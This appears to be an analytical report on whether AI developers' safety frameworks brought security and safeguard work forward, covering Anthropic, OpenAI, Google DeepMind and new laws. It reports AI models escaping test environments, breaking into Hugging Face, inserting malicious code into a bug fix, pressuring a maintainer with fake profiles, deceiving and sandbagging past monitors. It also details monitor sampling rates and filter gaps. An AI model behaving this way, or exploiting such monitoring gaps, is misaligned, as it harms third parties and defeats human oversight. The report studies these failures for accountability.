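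Anthropic first called the technique "provable inference" but renamed it "inference verification" because it wants high assurance by any of several methods and thinks the old name suggested too narrow an approach. That is a fair engineering reason, but the new goal is slightly weaker than the one stated in April, when the technique was to "provably" tie answers to weights.

### The goal that Anthropic retired

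Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public description of the character and principles it wants Claude to have. The goal was to keep the text current, check training data against it, and assess whether Claude's behaviour matched it. Anthropic also meant to test the assessments, probably on models that it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

Anthropic had promised to update the public text within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July, it changed the rule so that the 90 days would run from the internal or external deployment of a model trained on the new text. If staff revised the text on 1 March and began using a model trained on it on 1 June, the deadline would move from 30 May to 30 August. Anthropic described the change as a clarification.

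Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date. Some parts had gone well. It was assessing its models against the Constitution, and its recent system cards all included evidence from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It had tested its assessments on misbehaving models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also stopped the routine check of training data, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

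Anthropic had been highly confident of meeting the parts of this goal that did not depend on interpretability and only moderately confident about the rest, but the interpretability work was ready on time and the testing fell short. Anthropic had said it would try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it could not carry them out. It said it retired this one to think about which goals work best for alignment, the work of keeping the models themselves from causing harm, but outsiders can't tell whether that was the whole reason.

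Alignment is now the only one of the Roadmap's four areas without a dated goal. Anthropic has promised to keep updating the public Constitution and to publish more of its thinking later.

### Dates that do not move with the models

Nick Joseph's colleagues found it hard to work towards ASL-3 because their deadline depended on a model's abilities rather than a date. The Roadmap gives a team a date to plan around, 1 July 2027, but that date does not move earlier if dangerous models arrive sooner.

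Anthropic expected to have accomplished most of its goals by the time its models could automate the work of top research teams, perhaps in early 2027. When it told regulators in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, the central records and the automated investigations were still unfinished, the alignment goal had been dropped, and the broad security improvements were almost eight months away. That statement rested on models Anthropic expected to build, so the real gap between the capability and the protections may be smaller. Still, unlike the old policy, which tied the protections to the model, the new one lets either arrive first.

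### What the critics want back

Critics of the rewrite mostly accept that the Roadmap is useful, but object to what Anthropic gave up for it. thezvi thinks the most important omission is a gate before release, where Anthropic must stop unless it has met some condition. He calls version 3.0 a plan of action and says this much flexibility requires an equal amount of trust. Anthropic must still make strong arguments that its models are safe, but it decides which arguments are strong. He writes that if a company only has to convince itself, "you can always do that if it's sufficiently important to you".

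A company that expects to pause some day has to prepare for it, for example by making sure that its contracts and product plans could survive a delay. He also fears that nobody will do this once the policy no longer calls for it. He thinks the measures planned for the AI research threshold are good in themselves but do little about its central danger, which is that models might improve faster than anyone can manage.

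Oliver Habryka, who had complained in 2023 that the policy lacked teeth, was angrier about how Anthropic had described it. Karnofsky argued that the policy had always contained an exception for careless competitors. Habryka replied that the employees he spoke to had never presented it as conditional on what other companies did, and that if it was, Anthropic could have written that into the policy. He also thought that AI safety groups had put too much of their talent and money into tests and conditional commitments, and too little into campaigning for direct limits on AI development. Karnofsky drew the opposite lesson, because in those years he had seen even less political support for an immediate slowdown.

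By the autumn, the complaint had spread well beyond specialists. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision to drop the unilateral commitments to pause, and that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Such a wide range of signatories is good evidence that the company has lost trust, but weaker evidence about its safeguards.

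GovAI's Williams and Freund had mixed views of the rewrite. They disliked it at first, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the commitment would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps attention from regulators, in a way that publishing a report admitting high risk would not. But they had never thought a pause likely. If Anthropic had retained the commitment and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little danger. They concluded that being honest about the constraints was better than retaining a commitment the company would not follow.

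They were less comfortable with Anthropic setting the goals, judging its own progress and choosing what to redact, which they described as "grading its own homework". They suggested that it could commit to a minimum number of staff or amount of money for the Roadmap's goals, or require the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. The first idea seems especially useful. In May, Anthropic postponed the isolated environment because it wanted the same resources for other security work, and a promised minimum would have made that trade-off visible in advance. It would also give outsiders something to check long before a goal fell due.

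### Holding back a model without a rule

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused training of its unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported that this followed two incidents, one of them a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced a delay to the next model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic had put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

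Anthropic held models back twice in the same year that it dropped its promise to do so. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. He was right in the strict sense that no clause of the policy required either pause. But the delays are evidence against the fear that a company without a rule will never stop.

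They count against the Roadmap as well. Its hardest security goal was meant to bring protections up to the level Anthropic's models needed, but in November the chief executive decided that security needed more time. A public goal with a date had not been enough, so Anthropic fell back on the measure the Roadmap was supposed to make unnecessary.

The old rule would probably have demanded much more than six weeks, since Karnofsky thought that meeting it could take a pause of years. He would answer that the old rule would have put Anthropic under enormous pressure not to declare the threshold met, and the November declaration gives his argument some support. But if METR's evaluators were right to suspect that the mid-July models had already met the threshold, the declaration came late. Anthropic had also judged itself below the threshold in August, even though no pause was at stake.

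The delay may also have cost less than people assumed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but if investors don't punish a short delay for security, the commercial argument against a rule is weaker than it looked in February. Staff who have watched the company stop twice may also take the possibility of a third stop more seriously than they took the old clause.

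The outcome still depends on the people in charge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He describes the company's recent steps as a voluntary start on the laws he wants, and hopes to formalise them over time.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but thought it did not go nearly far enough. He expects making the risk very small to take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. On that view, both a six-week delay and a better Roadmap would fall far short.

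Anthropic could begin training its next model in January 2027. Its deadline for the broad security improvements is 1 July, and its policy does not require it to complete them before training begins.

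## Have other developers' frameworks had the same effect?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies like Anthropic's. If a written threshold makes a company protect its models sooner, some of the other developers should show signs of it. OpenAI has published the most evidence, but most of it dates from the summer of 2026, when its models broke into another company's systems, so the framework's effect is hard to separate from the incident's.

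### Three thresholds at OpenAI

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as a guide for spotting progress in dangerous abilities and planning a response, and says it "has already guided us through other capability transitions". Anthropic makes a stronger claim for its policy, that it works as a forcing function, which would push people to do work they might otherwise put off as well as help those who already intend to do it.

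OpenAI's current rules date from *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". A group of internal safety leaders recommends whether to go ahead, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first check that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly.

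*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 text clearer than the old one but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had a similar weakness, since it set no pass mark.

OpenAI has treated models as reaching a new level three times, and each time it announced its preparations shortly before the release.

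| Level | Protections OpenAI described | Public warning | First release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in biology | Stronger safeguards, more testing, outside experts, extra security controls | June 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
| High in cybersecurity | Layered safeguards, automated monitoring, identity checks for some users | 10 December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 |
| Critical in cybersecurity | Stricter isolation, encryption, monitoring of all use with tools | 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 |

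The biology case closely resembles Anthropic's. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, two months after Claude Opus 4 came out. OpenAI had no firm evidence that the agent would help a novice make a biological weapon, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. They included a fast classifier that picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a slower model, which judged whether the content was dangerous. Anthropic later adopted a similar two-stage design to use less compute.

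Two months before OpenAI released a model that could pose a High cybersecurity risk, it began planning as though its new models could do so, Bloomberg reported (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). Anthropic had made a similar decision after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it chose to protect its next top model regardless of test results. OpenAI's preparation was less complete, since it launched GPT-5.3-Codex knowing that testers had found universal jailbreaks in its monitor.

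The gaps between warning and release were about a month, 57 days and 27 days. No company could design, build and test all these protections in that time, so much of the work must have started earlier. OpenAI's announcements don't give a start date or describe any project that the framework moved ahead of another. They show that the company tied its safeguards to a threshold, but not that the threshold made the safeguards arrive sooner.

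### An accident and a threshold in the same summer

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both events as reasons for tighter protections. The details make it possible to partly separate the two.

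Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused runs of its frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI had rated Sol only High, so the Critical threshold can't explain that rule.

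The August finding about Astra added to this:

- OpenAI extended the monitoring to everything Astra did with tools, including ordinary use by staff.
- It applied its strictest security rules to all work involving Astra, and paused whatever did not meet them.
- It strengthened the protection of model weights, including by encrypting them.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, and said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of Astra jobs were still paused on 18 August. The framework therefore made OpenAI do costly work on a model it had not released, even though OpenAI could have argued that the accident involved a different model.

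But the break-in seems to have caused the larger change, a shift of resources to safety of the kind a forcing function is supposed to produce. Before July, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored all training with tools. By then it had been treating models as High for cybersecurity for five months, and in February the Midas Project had alleged that its framework already required protection against misbehaving models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped.

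OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and restarted its largest run on 28 August. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. This finding was much less ambiguous than Anthropic's about biological weapons, because a cyberattack in a test is a real attack on real software, whereas a plan for a biological weapon is evidence of danger only if somebody can carry it out. Astra solved every task on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, staff built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and during that test the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer.

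The new protections had mixed results. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. The threshold had also made OpenAI extend its monitoring to Astra, but the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

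Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits on Astra would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate defensive work.

OpenAI's announcements don't specify which attackers its improved protection of the weights would stop. The company released Astra four weeks after deciding that the model might be Critical, and RAND expects the measures needed to stop the most capable states to take about five years. Unless OpenAI had started years earlier, the security it requires for a Critical model must be well below what would stop those states.

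### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

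This decision probably did not come from the framework. Its thresholds measure what a model can do, and Jain's reasons were about how the model behaved. The 2025 version lists deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards only as research categories, which OpenAI studies but for which it has set no level at which it must act. The framework may still have played a part, because OpenAI believes a model with Critical cyber abilities also needs protection against its own misconduct, and it would presumably have rated the new Astra Critical. But the decision more likely came from OpenAI's requirement, introduced in August, for stronger evidence of good behaviour. That requirement was part of an approach OpenAI described as extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

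In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave the company a fair bit of credit but objected that a private company should not be the one to decide. Like Anthropic's pause in November, the decision to scrap Astra 6.1 shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a model when no published rule requires it. Outsiders also have no published standard for checking the next decision.

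### A review between stages

OpenAI has since moved towards checks that do not depend on a capability threshold. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or postpone the release.

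OpenAI uses different protections at each stage. During research, it does not yet trust the model to behave, so it trains the model without internet access and monitors everything the model does. Staff use brings a different risk because the model can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Before allowing it, OpenAI tests the model's behaviour and installs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. Before public release, it adds wider testing, including by outsiders for the most capable models.

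This is close to the gate that critics wanted Anthropic to restore. It applies to a frontier model whether or not the model has crossed a threshold, so a company can't avoid it by finding that the model falls just short of one. Safeguard teams also have two deadlines, one before any employee uses the model for ordinary work and one before the public uses it. But the reviewers are still internal, and 日本時事新聞 reports only that the Safety Advisory Group *may* check the decisions at each stage.

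The document followed another lapse. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured system for looking up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. Under the August rules for the most serious alerts, they were supposed to pause it unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was in that group, they took about five times as long as the rules allowed. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It has also built a central control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

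OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power companies use to show that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework to make the practice standard.

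On this evidence, OpenAI's framework and protections influenced each other. Staff learned from the accidents that their protections had gaps, and OpenAI is now rewriting the framework to cover them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

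Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of ability, so that staff have time to respond before a model reaches that level. Anthropic had the same aim with its warning evaluations, but Google DeepMind has reported that alerts have gone off and how it responded.

In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that a revised model might reach the full threshold within months. It reported that it had sped up its work on protections and was putting in place a response plan that included more frequent testing. That August, the Deep Think version of Gemini 2.5 set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company released it with additional safeguards as a precaution.

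The cyber alert is the closest match outside Anthropic to how a forcing function is supposed to work, because a written rule led staff to speed up before the protection was due. The company's account is too brief to tell whether "sped up" meant a large reassignment of engineers or a few extra meetings.

Google DeepMind has also been more specific than OpenAI about protecting weights. Its February 2025 framework matched its thresholds to RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL2 for a model that gives significant help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research. The recommendation for the weapons threshold is a lower bar than Anthropic's ASL-3.

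The company presented these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one developer's security would do little for society if others left comparable models exposed. Anthropic reached a similar position a year later, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Both approaches have the same weakness, since a recommendation to an industry does not give any particular security team a deadline.

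### Less evidence from the rest

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published frameworks in February 2025, and xAI completed its own that August. None of the four appears to have claimed, as Anthropic has, that its framework brought particular security or safeguard work forward. Amazon reported in 2025 that its Nova Premier model was below the thresholds in its framework. If so, the framework did not require anything new. xAI filters requests about biological and chemical weapons, but a policy, the risk of bad publicity or the example of its rivals could have prompted the filters.

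Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Both had frameworks throughout, so having one does not explain the difference. A company may also do the work without writing about it, so the lack of claims from these four is weak evidence against the effect. But it does mean that most of the evidence for the effect comes from companies that chose to publicise it.

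### When the law requires a framework

California now requires some developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The requirement comes from SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to a summary by TensorFeed, a technology site, the law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties, including the framework requirement, fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If these developers materially change their framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

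The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. The fine matters less than the possibility that a state official will demand internal records and publicly establish that a company broke its commitments.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, but it does not set a minimum level of security. Developers have to follow whatever plan they describe, so one that describes strong protection takes on a legal risk that rivals with weaker plans may not share. The law's rule on changes to frameworks would not have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4, because the company published its reasons at the time.

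In response to new Californian and European laws, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document on 28 May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit those rules. It applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says also contains internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Keeping the two documents separate may make it easier to keep ambitious goals without turning each one into a legal duty. It may also put the most demanding promises outside the document that regulators are most likely to enforce.

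OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released and "in some cases internally", for risks from a model getting around oversight. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so whether the framework would cover a similar case depends on how OpenAI interprets that phrase.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Legislators revised it to follow California's approach closely, so it also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other subjects, security for unreleased weights. Neither state specifies which attackers developers must stop.

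European rules go further on security. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the models and their physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

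The Code requires signatories to set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. Signatories decide how much protection is enough. But Anthropic, which two months earlier had removed employees with access to the weights from the attackers its ASL-3 standard covers, can no longer leave insiders out of its goal altogether.

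The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have already reached. A regulator can now ask to see that estimate and compare it with the date the security work began.

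## What can outsiders see and check about security and safeguard investment?

People without a regulator's powers have to judge a company's investment by what it publishes, what goes wrong, and what the few outsiders it lets in report. Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic because, as The Next Web noted in August, no rival had published anything comparable about the failures of its own safeguards.

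### Staffing

In May 2024, about 8% of Anthropic's employees worked on security, and the company expected that share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers. A year later, it had fallen to 5.2%. Anthropic counted the commitment as fulfilled because the ASL-3 standard had anticipated that 5 to 10% of employees would need to work on security.

Anthropic gave no headcount with either figure. If total staff grew by a factor of *g*, the security team grew by a factor of *g* × 5.2/8, or 0.65*g*, so the team got bigger only if the company grew by more than about 54%.

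| Growth in total staff, May 2024 to May 2025 | Security staff per 1,000 original employees | Change in the security team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 → 52 | −35% |
| 54% | 80 → 80 | None |
| 100% | 80 → 104 | +30% |
| 200% | 80 → 156 | +95% |

Anthropic was hiring quickly that year, so the team very probably grew, but more slowly than the rest of the company. If the company doubled, it added 24 people in security and 976 elsewhere for every 1,000 employees it started with.

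Some of that gap is harmless, because a system that requires two people to approve access to the weights costs about as much to build for 500 employees as for 1,000. But every new employee brings a laptop and an account that someone could hijack, so the work of protecting them grows with the company. In 2024, Anthropic considered compromised insider devices its highest risk.

The share also depends on who counts as "security-adjacent", and an engineer who spends half her time limiting outgoing data might or might not count. In a company of 1,000 people, 5.2% is 52 employees, so reclassifying three of them would put the company below its own 5% floor. A company that close to the floor has a reason to count generously.

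Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes weight security but doesn't give the share of staff who work on it. Comparable shares from other developers are hard to find. OpenAI gives a figure for the computing its monitoring uses. A company can't inflate that kind of figure by relabelling staff, but it doesn't measure how well the monitoring works.

Job advertisements can reveal a company's plans before staffing figures do. In May 2024, Anthropic was looking for a Risk Manager to develop independent checks on its policy, and it thought it might eventually need its own internal audit team. But an advertisement doesn't show whether anyone took the job. If it stays up for six months, the company may be hiring steadily or may be unable to find a suitable candidate.

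### Certificates, audits and bounties

By May 2025, Anthropic held four security and management certifications, which outside assessors grant after examining a company's records and procedures.

| Certification | What the assessor examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether the controls the company describes worked over a period of months | Whether those controls would stop a skilled attacker |
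| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing security risks | How much risk it chooses to accept |
| CSA STAR Level 2 | Whether its cloud security meets an industry list of controls | Protections specific to model weights |
| ISO 42001 | Whether it has a working system for managing its AI | How well its safeguards resist attack |

Many ordinary software companies hold at least one of these certifications because business customers ask for them. They are useful evidence, checked by someone outside the company, that Anthropic does the basics consistently. They are little evidence of whether a criminal gang could copy Claude's weights, since no standard assessor tests for that.

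In 2024, Anthropic outlined a more demanding check. Before relying on ASL-3 security, it would list its controls in detail, have experts with no stake in the outcome review them, and ask the board for approval. Outside auditors did examine the initial design, and Anthropic also described regular penetration tests, in which hired experts attack its systems to find weaknesses.

Anthropic did not publish the auditors' findings or the results of the penetration tests. Outsiders therefore know that experts attacked the systems, but not how long they had or how far they got. If Anthropic had reported, for example, that testers spent six weeks trying to reach decoy weights, and named the barriers that stopped them, outsiders would have learned more than they did from all four certifications.

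Bug bounties are easier to check because outsiders take part in them, but the rewards are a poor measure of investment. If Anthropic paid its top reward of $45,000 a hundred times in a year, it would spend $4.5 million. The larger expense is paying the staff who read the reports and retrain the classifiers, which doesn't appear in any public figure.

### What the stock market filing adds

Anthropic applied on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Companies can face lawsuits over misleading statements in such filings, so the financial figures are more dependable than those in a blog post. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company used 93 of the filing's 335 pages, about 28%, to list risks to investors. SpaceX, a rival AI developer since it absorbed xAI, used 38 pages out of more than 250.

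Anthropic warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Safety frameworks are meant to prevent this failure, so the warning is notable, but it is weak evidence about spending on security. Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from being sued later, and a company would include the same warning whether it spent heavily on security or neglected it.

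The main financial figures come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), in which the commentator Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. None of his ten main findings gives a figure for security or safeguards. Companies normally include security and safeguard salaries in broad categories like research or administration, so outsiders can't pick them out.

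The totals show that a shortage of cash did not hold security back. IFP estimated that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic could find that much, although its computing commitments are about six times its cash. Experienced people, managers' attention and time are scarcer than money.

Mowshowitz also thought the filing played down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal business. The company has the opposite incentive in its safety reports, so they will probably emphasise sacrifice more than the filing does, and growth less.

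### Breaches, leaks and escapes

If the investment worked, the outcomes of attacks should reflect it. The incidents of 2026 offer such evidence, but few of them tested the protection of model weights.

*Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) reported in March on leaked documents in which Anthropic described Mythos, then unreleased, as its most capable model yet and warned of its cyber risks. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip about contractors who had a key to its models. It cut off their access within 90 minutes, but they had already had access for several weeks.

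In July, Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by its own models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed a misconfigured test environment, run by an outside firm, that had left the models connected to the internet.

The most precise numbers come from the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, with the models' normal safeguards removed and internet access switched on. According to rud.is, models took unsanctioned action against real targets in ten of those runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for a public software project. The agent also created fake online profiles to pressure the person in charge of the project, according to a letter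 to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar (2026).

In October, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. The trade publication eSecurity Planet reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken its bug bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

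That intrusion did not test the barriers around the weights. But salary records and internal messages would help a thief work out whom to impersonate or bribe, so the security of business systems has some bearing on the security of the weights.

Nobody stole weights in any of these incidents, but that is weak evidence of good security because theft would be rare even at a badly protected company. Suppose the chance of theft in a year is 2% under a strong programme and 20% under a weak one, and an outsider initially thinks the company is equally likely to have either. After a year without a theft, she should put the chance that the programme is strong at about 55%. If the company would notice only half of all thefts, a year without a *reported* theft raises her estimate only to about 52%.

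The number of incidents companies report is also a bad way to compare them. A company that has 10 incidents, notices eight and publishes them all will look worse than one that has 30, notices six and publishes three. Detection was a problem in 2026. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents".

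### How much the monitors read

Anthropic has published more detail about how it monitors its own models as they work than about almost any other safeguard. The figures it published have proved less reliable than they first seemed.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a Claude model that checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands Claude produced for more than 90% of employees. The model raised about 10,000 alerts a week. A second model removed common false alarms, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In tests, the first model caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, 98% of another 46 and all of another 37.

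The February figures were accurate, but they covered only the supervisor, the strongest part of the system. Anthropic had not tested the filter that came after it. The August report included results for the filtering stage of a newer system, and thezvi noticed that this stage cut false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases discarded most of the real alarms. If a supervisor catches 91% of attacks and a filter then discards half of those, the whole system catches about 45%.

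The August report also gave separate rates for different kinds of internal traffic, listed here from the account by rud.is:

| Traffic inside Anthropic | Share the monitors read |
|---|---|
| Claude's reasoning in the most common agent tools | All |
| Actions with possible impact by common coding agents | 25% |
| Claude's reasoning elsewhere, when it uses tools | 5% |
| Other traffic in which a model uses tools | 0.2% |
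| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that worried Anthropic most all happened in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%. If the monitor picks requests at random, an agent that makes ten incriminating requests in that traffic has about a 2% chance that the monitor reads any of them. With 100 requests, the chance is about 18%. The monitor must then recognise the problem, and the filter must let the alert through. By August, researchers were reading about 50 cases a week, up from 20 in February.

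A staff member from METR, an outside organization, spent three weeks in February and March looking for ways around Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic reported that none was as severe as those it already knew about. thezvi first took this as good news, then decided it was not, because it means Anthropic had found the worst known holes itself and had not closed them.

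Anthropic described those holes only in the unredacted report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. That is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot judge how serious the holes are. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had made its monitoring more thorough and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Its policy requires the next Risk Report by mid-February 2027, and readers will then be able to compare the sampling rates.

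Those rates are more useful than the risk ratings that head each report, because a reader can see that 0.2% is a small sample but can't tell whether a "low" risk means one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with Anthropic raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic made the change out of caution, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and thezvi notes that neither term has a strict definition.

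### The people who see more

Several groups can see more than the public, but most of them can do only a limited amount with what they learn.

| Who | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers of a Risk Report | Everything except what the law or legal rights prevent Anthropic from sharing | Publish their judgement, including on the redactions |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Regular briefings and the Risk Reports | Request an outside review, approve the reviewers and elect directors |
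| At least 200 employees | The unredacted Risk Report | Report concerns, anonymously if they wish |
| Other staff with regular clearance | A lightly redacted Risk Report | The same |
| Firm that checks compliance about once a year | Whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | Assess procedure, but not results |

Outside reviewers matter most because they can both see the evidence and publish a conclusion. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The report described METR's role as a trial of "a potential future accountability process" (Anthropic, 2025). METR saw the redacted passages, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether they should have been redacted.

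METR then reviewed part of the February 2026 report, using material that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion, though this doesn't mean that the risk was high. The review is good evidence that METR is willing to disagree with the company in public.

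These reviews take time. METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research 83 days after the report came out. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. Anthropic also allows itself up to 30 days between the last events a report covers and the report's publication, and it used all 30 in August. By the time METR published its review, the latest events under review were nearly four months old.

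METR's reviews covered automated research, not weight security. The policy doesn't bar a reviewer from examining weight security, and that reviewer would see the caveats that Anthropic redacted in August for six of its ten controls. A published opinion on those caveats would answer more questions about weight security than another list of controls would.

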